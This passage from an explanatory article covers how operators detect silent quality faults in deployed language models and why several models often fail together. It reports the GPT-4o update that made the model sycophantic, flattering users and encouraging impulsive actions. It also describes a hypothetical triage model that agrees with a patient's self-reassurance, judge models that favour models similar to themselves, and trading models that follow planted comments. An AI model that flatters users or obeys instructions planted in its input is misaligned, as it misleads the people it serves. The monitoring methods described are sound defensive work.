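None of these changes affected the API, so they would not have reached a customer who called the model directly. But a hospital group has its own prompt and its own rules for what to keep from earlier messages, so its programmers can make the same mistakes, with fewer people to report them.

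Complaints don't always lead to a single clear cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI's Codex team investigated complaints that its coding agent was getting worse. The team found gradual shifts in behaviour and several small problems, but no single large fault.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

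OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), attributes the sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's responses and adjust the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together reduced the influence of the main score, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An OpenAI model designer also said the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

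Before launch, the automated evaluations generally looked good. So did an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave a small number of users the new model and compared their ratings and usage with other users'. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it released the model because the users in the A/B test had responded well.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it partly measured users' approval. People often like agreement, so a more sycophantic model can earn more approval. The model had also been trained partly on users' ratings. A larger test of the same kind would only have made the company more confident in the wrong decision.

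OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24 and finished it the next day. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that users complained the model had become obsequious. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The fault lasted less than a week, much less than Anthropic's routing error. It affected everyone at once, and any reader could recognise the obsequious tone.

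### Who would notice in a background deployment

The sorter's model could have the same fault, a tendency to validate what people say. If a patient writes, "I've had a tight chest since this morning, but I'm sure it's just stress," the model might agree and label the message "routine". No one would notice the flattery, because the output is one word. The patient would wait and probably blame the hospital. The clinician who finally opened the message would see that it should have come sooner, but this also happens with some messages when the sorter is healthy.

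Patients don't know the model exists, so they have no reason to complain about it, and each clinician sees too few cases to recognise a trend. The company that supplies the model may have strict limits on reading its customers' traffic. That leaves the hospital group, which will find the fault only if it has arranged to check for it.

Customers who run a model in the background get some protection from chat users, who read the model's output and may complain about faults. In 2025, such complaints led to the repair of servers that also handled API calls. But this protection works only when the same fault affects both groups and chat users dislike the result. A fault that weakens a model's judgement of clinical urgency, or one in a small model that few people chat with, would not prompt such complaints.

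### Continuous graded samples

The most direct method is to have people grade a random sample of outputs. Each day the hospital group could choose 100 of its 10,000 messages at random and ask a nurse to label them without seeing the model's labels. The sample should be random because the messages that clinicians complain about are unrepresentative.

The number of graded answers needed to detect a fall in accuracy from p₁ to p₂, using separate samples from before and after, is approximately

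n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

for each sample. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real fall at 80%. For a fall from 95% to 93%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0651) ÷ 0.0004, or about 2,200.

| Fault | Accuracy before and after | Graded answers in each sample |
|---|---|---|
| Costs 2 points on every message | 95% and 93% | About 2,200 |
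| Costs 20 points on 1% of messages | 95% and 94.8% | About 190,000 |
| The same fault, sampling only the affected messages | 95% and 75% | About 50 |

The required number of answers is inversely proportional to the square of the fall, so a fall one tenth as large requires roughly a hundred times as many. The hospital group would have to grade every message for 19 days to collect 190,000 answers, and by then an engineer might have repaired the fault or made another change.

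The difference between 190,000 and 50 comes entirely from knowing which group to check. The queue software should therefore record which model version, server region, prompt version and clinic each label came from, as far as the supplier discloses them, so that analysts can compare the groups separately. These comparisons need a stricter threshold, because 20 of them at the 5% level will produce one false alarm on average even if nothing is wrong. Analysts should also allow for clustering, because with sticky routing several failures may come from one server and provide less evidence than the same number of independent failures.

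Testing every day also causes false alarms, because a healthy sorter would fail a test at the 5% level about 18 times a year. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) instead treats monitoring as *change-point detection*. The operator updates a running statistic with each new score and raises an alarm the first time it crosses a threshold set to keep false alarms rare.

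One well-known version, CUSUM, keeps a running total that never falls below zero. To watch for a rise in the error rate from 5% to 7%, the nurse's monitoring program adds ln(0.07 ÷ 0.05) = 0.336 for each wrong label and subtracts 0.021 for each right one. The total tends to drift down to zero while the sorter is healthy and to climb after the fault begins. With an alarm threshold of 5, detection takes about 1,100 graded messages on average, and a healthy sorter causes a false alarm about once in 45,000. At 100 messages a day, the delay is about 11 days, and a false alarm occurs about every 15 months. Grading more messages per day shortens the delay proportionally.

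### Comparison with a pinned version

An operator can get more from each graded message by running it through two versions, the current one and an older one that it has kept unchanged, or *pinned*. Most messages are easy or hard for both. Only those where one version is right and the other wrong provide evidence of a difference. If f is the share of such messages and d is the fall in accuracy, the number of messages needed is approximately

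n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × f ÷ d²

If the new version gets 3% of messages wrong that the old one got right, and corrects another 1%, then f is 4% and d is 2 points. The formula gives about 785 messages. The nurse labels each message once for both versions, so the comparison takes 785 judgements instead of the 4,400 needed for two separate samples.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach from statistician Quinn McNemar's 1947 test. The null hypothesis is that when the two versions differ, each is equally likely to be right. The paper applies the test to language models compressed to reduce running costs. On about 20,000 questions, the test detected a fall of 0.3 percentage points in a large Llama model's accuracy. Treating the two scores as independent would typically overstate the uncertainty about twofold and miss falls of this size.

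In a paired test, some answers change even when there is no fault. When Kübler and colleagues reran a smaller Llama model, or moved it to different hardware or software that should not have mattered, between 1.3% and 2.8% of its answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. These changes balanced out, but they make a rare fault harder to detect. For a fault that lowers accuracy by 20 points on 1% of messages, with another 1.3% of messages flipping harmlessly, the formula gives about 29,000 messages, which is far below 190,000 but still too many for a nurse to review. Kübler and colleagues also suggest dropping questions whose answers never flip, since these add work but no evidence. In one large benchmark, they could remove almost half the questions and keep most of the useful ones.

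A pinned model can share the fault that the operator is using it to detect. In August 2025, Anthropic's service was faulty although the company had not changed Sonnet 4. A customer who compared two models through that service could have found both worse, or neither, depending on the routing. For a reliable comparison, the operator needs to run the old version on separate servers or have stored its answers before the fault.

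### Canary questions

*Canary questions* are fixed test inputs that an operator adds to the normal stream of requests. Their correct answers are known in advance, so no one has to grade the results. The hospital group might send the sorter an invented message about crushing chest pain every few minutes and raise an alarm if the label is anything other than "urgent".

If a healthy model always gets the canaries right, a single wrong answer is evidence of a fault, so detecting one takes far fewer canaries than ordinary messages. A fault that lowers accuracy by 20 points on 1% of requests would make one canary in 500 fail. The chance of at least one failure in n canaries is then 1 − 0.998ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 1,500 canaries. This calculation assumes that the fault affects canaries as often as real messages. It may affect them less often, because questions that a model always gets right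 are usually easy ones, which are the last to go wrong.

A canary can be even simpler if it only has to detect that something has changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 online model services every hour for over four months and requested one token in response. They recorded the probabilities that each service reported for the most likely tokens, and compared each set of 24 hourly results with the previous 24. A year of this test costs 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for running a small algebra test every hour. The one-token test was also slightly better than the algebra test at detecting models that the researchers had deliberately altered.

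They found 37 suspected changes that providers had not announced. No provider confirmed a specific change, though one said it made changes regularly. Thirty-four of the suspected changes involved models whose weights are public, which customers might expect to stay fixed. In principle, anyone can download such a model and check it, but a customer who calls it through someone else's servers has no assurance that it is unchanged.

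The method shows that a service has changed, but not whether it has become worse. It also needs the probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable services on the OpenRouter gateway supplied. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses the harder case where a customer sees only the answers. Hourly probes would also usually miss a fault like the early routing error, which affected 0.8% of requests, because on most days none of the 24 probes would be misrouted. They work best as a cheap trigger for a graded comparison.

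### Delayed ground truth

Later events show whether some decisions were right, without anyone having to grade them. For example, a cardholder disputes a payment that the fraud check let through, or a change to a program breaks it a week later. The hospital group could look for patients who went to an emergency department within two days of a message that the sorter labeled "routine". This evidence, known as *delayed ground truth*, comes from outside the model, so it can reveal mistakes no one thought to test for.

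By the time the first results arrive, though, the sorter will have labeled another 20,000 messages. The evidence also leaves out some kinds of mistakes. If a fraud check blocks an honest payment, no later dispute reveals the error, and a patient who gives up waiting and goes to another hospital disappears from the records. The operator can find some of these mistakes by letting a small random share of cases bypass the model's decision, if that is safe. It is safe to send some "routine" messages straight to a nurse, but letting through payments that look fraudulent costs money.

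### Errors that repeat on every rerun

All of these methods except canaries need people or time. Another option is to ask the model the same question several times and distrust it when the answers differ. A majority vote over three runs would reduce a sorter's 5% error rate to about 0.7% if its mistakes were independent.

Many errors aren't independent. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan et al., 2025) defines a *self-consistent error* as a wrong answer that the model gives every time, even if the wording varies. In its test, an error counts as self-consistent if the model's default answer and 15 more, generated with some randomness, all agree and are wrong. Suppose the sorter always mislabels the same 3% of messages and makes its other mistakes at random. A vote of three would then lower its error rate from 5% to about 3.1%. The votes would be unanimous on almost all the remaining mistakes,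 so a rule that sends disagreements to a nurse would miss those.

According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026), Tan and colleagues found that a method that looks for variation in meaning scored 0.88 for discrimination on inconsistent errors but 0.46 on self-consistent ones, where 0.5 is chance. Self-consistent errors were at least as common in larger models as in smaller ones, so better models may not remove them.

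Althoubi then investigated whether reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, makes the problem worse. Two Qwen3 models can run with reasoning on or off, so he could compare each with itself. For each question he calculated the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers were the same:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) ÷ [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number that gave the particular wrong answer a. If five of six wrong answers match, C is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. Reasoning raised the average C in all ten comparisons. With the larger model on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions, the average rose from 0.59 to 0.77.

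The models also made fewer mistakes when they reasoned, and the share of questions they got wrong more than half the time fell by a factor of 2.7 on average. The overall benefit of voting stayed about the same. So an operator shouldn't turn reasoning off to get more varied mistakes. But when a reasoning model is wrong, its answers vary less, so agreement among them is less useful for catching the mistake. Weighting votes by the model's confidence did not help, and none of the 280 combinations of method, model and test beat a plain majority vote.

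*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) offers the partial explanation that many questions have a particular wrong answer that the model tends to give. The paper's simulations of voting included a separate tendency of this kind for each question, but otherwise treated the samples as independent. They reproduced nearly all the agreement among wrong answers from five open-weight models. For GPT-4.1, they reproduced 81% to 93% of it on multiple-choice science questions, but only 59% to 78% on open-answer mathematics problems. A sorter with three labels is especially prone to matching errors, because an urgent message has only two wrong labels. Even if the model picked between them at random, two mistakes on the same message would match half the time.

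Agreement can still help choose which messages a nurse reads first, since the model is more likely to be wrong on messages where its answers vary. It can't replace the random sample, because only that sample would include messages the model consistently gets wrong.

Asking a different model is more promising than asking the same one again. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), repeat reviews by one model shared 52% to 62% of their findings, compared with 37% to 46% for reviews by different models. *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (2026) tested extra answers on mathematics problems where one vote could change the result. An extra answer from the same model did not improve accuracy, while one from a different model raised it by 24 percentage points. When the two models' roles were swapped, however, the extra vote lowered accuracy by 11 points. Two models can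 also make the same mistake, and *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that this looks just like agreement on the correct answer.

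## Correlated failure: why several models can fail together

A second model can catch mistakes that one model makes every time. The hospital group might run three message sorters from three companies and use whatever label at least two of them give. This helps less the more often the three fail on the same messages.

Failures of several systems are *correlated* when they coincide more often than independent failures would. If two sorters each mislabel 5% of messages independently, both will be wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of them, or 25 of the 10,000 messages that arrive each day. If both are wrong on 150 a day, something links their failures.

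The link may be a *common cause*, a single fault or condition that makes several systems fail at once, such as an expired certificate that cuts off all three sorters. Or it may be a *cascade*, in which one system's failure triggers the next. For example, one sorter stops, its messages go to the other two, and these slow down under the extra load. An operator can contain a cascade by limiting how much one system's problems affect the others. That doesn't help against a common cause, because the systems fail without affecting one another.

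Common causes can defeat redundancy, as Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. They credit the nuclear industry with developing the methods for studying these failures, beginning with a US reactor safety study in 1975.

### What models have in common

The most obvious common cause is shared weights, the numbers a model learns in training. If two software companies sell hospitals different products built on the same model, both products will tend to mislabel the same messages. Models with different weights may still have learned from similar data. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) points out that all the major language models train on large parts of the public internet, and suggests that later training on human feedback may push them towards similar answers.

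Models from one provider also share its servers and software, which is how a compiler bug in August 2025 affected at least two of Anthropic's models.

The models may also receive the same input. All three sorters read the same patient's words, and a patient who describes a heart attack as "a bit of indigestion" could mislead any of them. The sorters may also share a prompt. If the hospital group gives all three the line "requests for repeat prescriptions are routine", it gives them all the same fault. Buying from different companies removes the shared weights and servers, but leaves the shared input and, usually, much of the shared training data.

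### The beta-factor model

Safety engineers have a simple way to calculate how common causes affect failure rates. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* describes splitting a component's failure rate into a share β from common causes and a share 1 − β from independent failures. The model assumes that a common cause brings down every component in the group, according to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*.

Suppose each of the three sorters errs on p = 5% of messages. The common cause strikes on c = βp of messages, and all three are then wrong. On the other messages each sorter errs independently with probability q = (p − c) ÷ (1 − c), and the vote fails if at least two of them err. So:

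majority error = c + (1 − c) × (3q² − 2q³)

If β is zero, the majority errs on 0.7% of messages. If β is 60%, c is 3%, q is about 2.1%, and the majority errs on 3.1%. At that β, using three sorters instead of one would reduce the hospital group's wrong labels from 500 a day to about 310. If the sorters failed independently, the number would fall to about 73.

| Share of errors from a common cause (β) | Majority error, three models | Majority error, five models |
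|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| 60% | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| 100% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Even a β of 10% makes a vote of five models about five times as likely to be wrong as it would be if the models failed independently. As β rises, the two extra models become almost useless, because the vote's error rate can't fall below βp. With a β of 60%, three models from three companies have an error rate of 3.1%, so they do no better than the single sorter in the earlier example, which votes three times and always mislabels the same 3% of messages.

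The 60% is only an illustration, and the true β depends on the models and the task. The all-or-nothing assumption is also crude, since a shared weakness may affect two sorters but not the third. More detailed reliability models used in the nuclear industry allow for common causes that make only part of a group fail.

At error rates like these, the hospital group can test for independence directly. Among 1,000 messages graded by a nurse, both sorters should be wrong on two or three if they fail independently, and on about 30 if β is 60%. The test becomes impractical when failures must be extremely rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no feasible experiment could justify assuming independence at the failure rates that life-critical software requires.

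### Why adding models stops helping

The same limit appears in a formula for averages. Let σ² be the variance of one model's errors and ρ the average correlation between the errors of two models, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that they always coincide. For the average of N models:

variance = (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

Adding models shrinks (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N towards zero. It has no effect on ρσ², which doesn't contain N.

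For answers that are either right or wrong, σ² is p(1 − p), and the formula describes how much the share of wrong models varies from one message to the next. If the models are independent, that share settles near 5% on every message as N grows, so a majority is almost never wrong. If they are correlated, most of the models will be wrong together on some messages. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses an equivalent formula to show why adding models doesn't guarantee a more reliable vote.

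For the three sorters, σ² is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, and a β of 60% corresponds to a ρ of about 0.59. The variance is then 0.0065 + 0.0279 with three sorters and 0.0007 + 0.0279 with thirty. Statisticians also express this as an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = N ÷ [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Three sorters are worth about 1.4 independent votes and thirty about 1.7, which is also the most that any number could reach.

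A common cause can limit how far voting reduces errors even when it isn't all-or-nothing. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyses models that share a source of difficulty which varies smoothly from case to case. If each model errs at rate p, the vote's error rate approaches Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) ÷ √ρ) as more models are added, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the correlation of the hidden scores that decide whether each model errs. With p at 5%, the vote's error rate can't fall below 1.0% when ρ is 0.5, or 3.3% when ρ is 0.8.

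### Independently written programs

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, several teams write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and a vote decides the output. The case for it depended on the assumption that separately written programs would fail independently.

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of that assumption, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted, and the researchers then ran it on one million more. A version failed a test if any of its 241 outputs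 differed from those of a carefully checked reference program.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed.

To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them, which must be 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One of their programs failed 231 times, including all 37 times that another failed. About half of the 45 faults appeared in two or more programs, including programs from different universities. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer also contained several shared faults.

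Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to the same mistake. They warned that their result came from one small application, and concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Supporters of the technique still attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. A later analysis by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that minor differences in how programmers work would probably do little to reduce shared faults.

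*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. The study combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the acceptance test. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected. The most common mistake was again geometrical. Many programs drew the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle containing them, which can be a different circle.

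Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 across all 17,296 possible groups of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of all individual failures. The other programs failed about 173 times each on average, so the advantage of a group of three over a typical program was considerably smaller than the drop from 387 to 131.

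In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) covered a wider range of work, with twelve models, five programming languages and 224 problems. Voting among three versions of a program achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and voting among five achieved 44%. When every version came from the same model, the figure fell below 30%. Changing the style of the prompt made almost no difference to which tests the programs failed, even when the prompt asked for an unconventional solution. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. For the hospital group, this suggests that rewording the sorter's prompt is a poor substitute for using a different model, and that a second model may help least with the unusual messages where the group most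 wants help.

### Do better models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of models' mistakes. It covers over 350 models and examines how often two of them choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

| Data | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
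| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Kim and colleagues' 60% is a different measure from the β of 60% in the worked example. β is the share of a model's errors that come from a common cause. Kim and colleagues' figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often both get a question wrong.

The chance baseline assumes that a mistaken model picks at random among the wrong options. On many questions one wrong option is more plausible than the rest, so part of the agreement may come from the questions and not from anything the models share. The cause hardly matters to a hospital group, since the patient gets the wrong label either way.

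After the researchers controlled for accuracy and other features, models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, by 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face data and 2 on HELM. On HELM, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was also associated with about 5 points more agreement. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has publicly stated any relationship between the models.

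Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. Two accurate models will agree most of the time simply because both are usually right, so the researchers designed a measure that removes this effect:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

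Chance agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. For two sorters that are each 95% accurate and choose among three labels, it is 0.95² + 0.05² ÷ 2, or 90.4%. If the sorters agree on 95% of messages, their similarity is (0.950 − 0.904) ÷ (1 − 0.904), or about 0.48. The full measure uses the probabilities the models give to each option, so it also distinguishes a confident answer from a near tie.

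When operators use one model to check another, the checker may favor models similar to itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others and found that all nine gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked a small model from its own family as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, though the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test.

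More similar mistakes don't necessarily mean more joint failures, because better models also make fewer mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* gives the relationship for two models with error rates p₁ and p₂:

joint error = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two sorters each err on 10% of messages and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong on 3.7%. If the hospital group replaces them with sorters that each err on 5% but whose errors have a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong on 3.1%. Patients are better off, but the second sorter now exposes only 38% of the first one's mistakes, down from 63%. An operator who keeps assuming the old rate will put too much trust in agreement between the sorters.

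Evidence is also mixed on whether more capable models fail more independently. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' programs failed in more distinctive ways, while weaker models shared simple mistakes. They tested code and included many small models, whereas Kim's leaderboards used multiple-choice questions, so the effect of capability may depend on the task.

### Trading agents that share information

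Similar models can also act together in systems that no single operator controls. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) studies this in simulated financial markets. It focuses on what economists call common exposure, where one shock hits many institutions at once, rather than contagion, where trouble passes from one institution to another.

The researchers began by giving seven models 64 trading scenarios, five times each. The scenarios varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' opinions. A sensible trader buys when the price is below the true value and sells when it is above. The researchers fitted a line to each model's trades to estimate this corrective behaviour, subtracted it, and compared what was left for each of the 21 pairs of models.

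The leftover behaviour was more strongly correlated in pairs of more capable models, with capability measured by two general tests unrelated to finance. A pair's average capability and whether the two models shared a provider together explained 48% of the variation in correlation between pairs with one test and 58% with the other, but sharing a provider had no significant effect. The variance of a single model's leftover behaviour was 0.021. By the formula above, averaging any number of such models could not reduce the variance below 0.010, about half the original.

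Ross and colleagues' sample is too small to establish their conclusion that buying from more providers doesn't address the main source of the correlation. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three same-company pairs. The leaderboard data, with hundreds of models, did show an effect of shared companies. The 21 pairs in Ross's sample also overlap, because each model appears in six of them, which makes the statistics look more certain than they are. The weakest model was a small Llama that scored 35% on one of the capability tests. If such a model trades erratically, its behaviour will correlate weakly with the other models', which could produce some of the trend without the strong models sharing any flaw.

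The researchers then put models into a simulated market for one asset, where the other traders bought and sold at random. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 and later dropped to 90. When the models received accurate information, they stabilised the market, keeping the price closer to the true value as their share of the traders grew. This held for Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Correlated behaviour did no harm here because the models were mostly right at the same time.

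In another version, every trader saw eight comments each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. The price was now further from the true value when models made up more of the market. When all the traders were models, the average error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders pushed the price in the right direction, which is worse than chance, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

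This is strong evidence that a shared input can turn a stabilising model into a harmful one, at least in a simulation. It is weaker evidence that different models can fail together, because each market contained only one model alongside the random traders. The comments also told the models to trade on the lower value, so the result may partly reflect the models following instructions in their input. The researchers ran each condition only three times, and real markets have many assets, traders who adapt and people who might check the news elsewhere. A hospital's messages can share an input in the same way, for instance if a popular website tells patients to describe chest pain as anxiety, although they have no price that feeds back into the next decision.

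### How often every model is wrong

Several studies from 2026 measure joint failure directly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, using 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 items. Independent models with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a panel of independent models.

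When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of items. "Wrong" here means different from the answer most human annotators gave. The annotators often disagreed among themselves, and Kohli deliberately included many contested items. People also disagree about what is urgent, so a sorter might face the same difficulty.

A vote among many models can do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting provided no way to tell which one.

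The highest correlations come from predictions about the future. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), the trading calls of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek had an error correlation of 0.96, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% if their errors had been independent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the forecasting errors of models from three companies correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because an event that surprises everyone gives every forecaster a similar error, even those who judged the odds sensibly.

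Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often every model in a large pool fails on the same question. That rate limits the accuracy of any system that selects one of the models' answers, whether by voting or by sending each question to the model most likely to get it right.

| Task | Models | Questions | Every model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, open answers | 67 | 330 | 17 (5.2%) |
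| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 (7.9%) |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 |
| Graduate science, open answers | Not all 52 | 79 | 10 (12.7%) |

The counts are small, so the true rate for mathematics could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. A mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure by every model, so some of the 17 could be errors in the test.

The science results show how much the format matters. With only a few options and dozens of models, at least one model will usually pick the right option, even if only by luck. A message sorter has three labels, so the hospital group might find that at least one of its models is right on nearly every message. That would be of little use unless the group could tell which model was right each time. Chen trained or prompted four programs to choose the best of 15 models for each question, and the most successful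 captured only 9% of the possible gain, an amount indistinguishable from zero.

Correlations between pairs of models implied that all 67 would fail together on about 2% of the mathematics questions, but they did so more than twice as often. Chen explains the gap with a version of the beta-factor model, in which some questions make every model fail, and proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often this happens. For example, suppose three sorters each mislabel 50 of 1,000 messages, and each pair is wrong together on 10. All three could then be wrong together on any number of messages from 0 to 10.

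| Where the overlaps fall | All three wrong | Exactly two wrong | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 10 messages for every pair | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| A different 10 messages for each pair | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The error rates and pairwise correlations are identical in the two cases, but a majority vote fails three times as often in the second. If the hospital group instead sends every disagreement to a nurse, the second case is safer, because the three sorters never all give a message the same wrong label. The group therefore needs to count joint failures under the rule it plans to use.

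Counting shared errors normally requires graded messages, but *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* describes a partial check that doesn't. An operator asks each model about two statements, exactly one of which is true, such as "this message needs an answer today" and "this message can wait until tomorrow". If two models each accept both statements, they have both accepted the false one, and the operator knows this without anyone reading the message. In the study's text answers, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted. It missed the rest because both models accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, so neither contradicted itself.

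## Whether using different models is worth its cost

Even if models often fail together, an operator may gain something by using several. Critics of *monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or closely similar ones, argue that the public also has a stake in the choice. Their case has four premises:

- Each organisation has good reason to adopt the best available model, so many end up with the same one.
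- Organisations that share a model, or parts of one, make mistakes about the same people.
- It is worse for every system to fail one person than for each system to fail a different person.
- Using different models would prevent much of this harm at a reasonable cost.

### How a more accurate model can leave everyone worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that each organisation can be right to adopt a shared model even though they are collectively worse off when they all do. In their set-up, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can have its own manager rank the candidates or use an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the managers make independent mistakes. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who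 is still available.

Suppose two hospitals each want one nurse, and the three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either hospital. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's ranking models, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a constant factor. With a factor of 2 for the managers and 2.2 for the algorithm, a manager ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The expected value of the nurse a hospital hires is then:

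| This hospital uses | Other hospital uses its manager | Other hospital uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own manager | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| The algorithm | 64.1 | 61.9 |

Each hospital does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Each then gets 61.9, but would have gotten 62.1 if both had kept their managers. When the hospitals share a ranking, the second one takes the next name on the same list, mistakes included, whereas a separate manager would assess the remaining candidates afresh. The best candidate goes unhired 12.4% of the time under the shared algorithm and 11.6% under the managers.

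The loss is small, and in this example it occurs only if the algorithm ranks the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, a hospital whose rival uses the algorithm would do better with its own manager, while above it both hospitals gain from sharing. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's own example, with three firms and four candidates, the drop is similarly small, from 0.552 to 0.551 per firm. They also give a case with a loss of about 4%, and a standard ranking model in which sharing does no harm.

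Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that if firms choose their rankings freely, the people they hire are worth at least half as much in total as under the best possible combination of choices. The proof assumes that no candidate has negative value and that each ranking is at least as likely to put two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. If rankings are biased so that the wrong order can be twice as likely as the right one, the guarantee falls from half to a fifth. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025) found in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* that firms can do much better by using a shared ranking strategically than by simply following it.

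These results depend on competition for something scarce. They may apply to software that ranks job applicants, but hospital groups that use the same message sorter don't compete for messages, so one group loses nothing when another adopts it.

### Evidence that systems fail the same people

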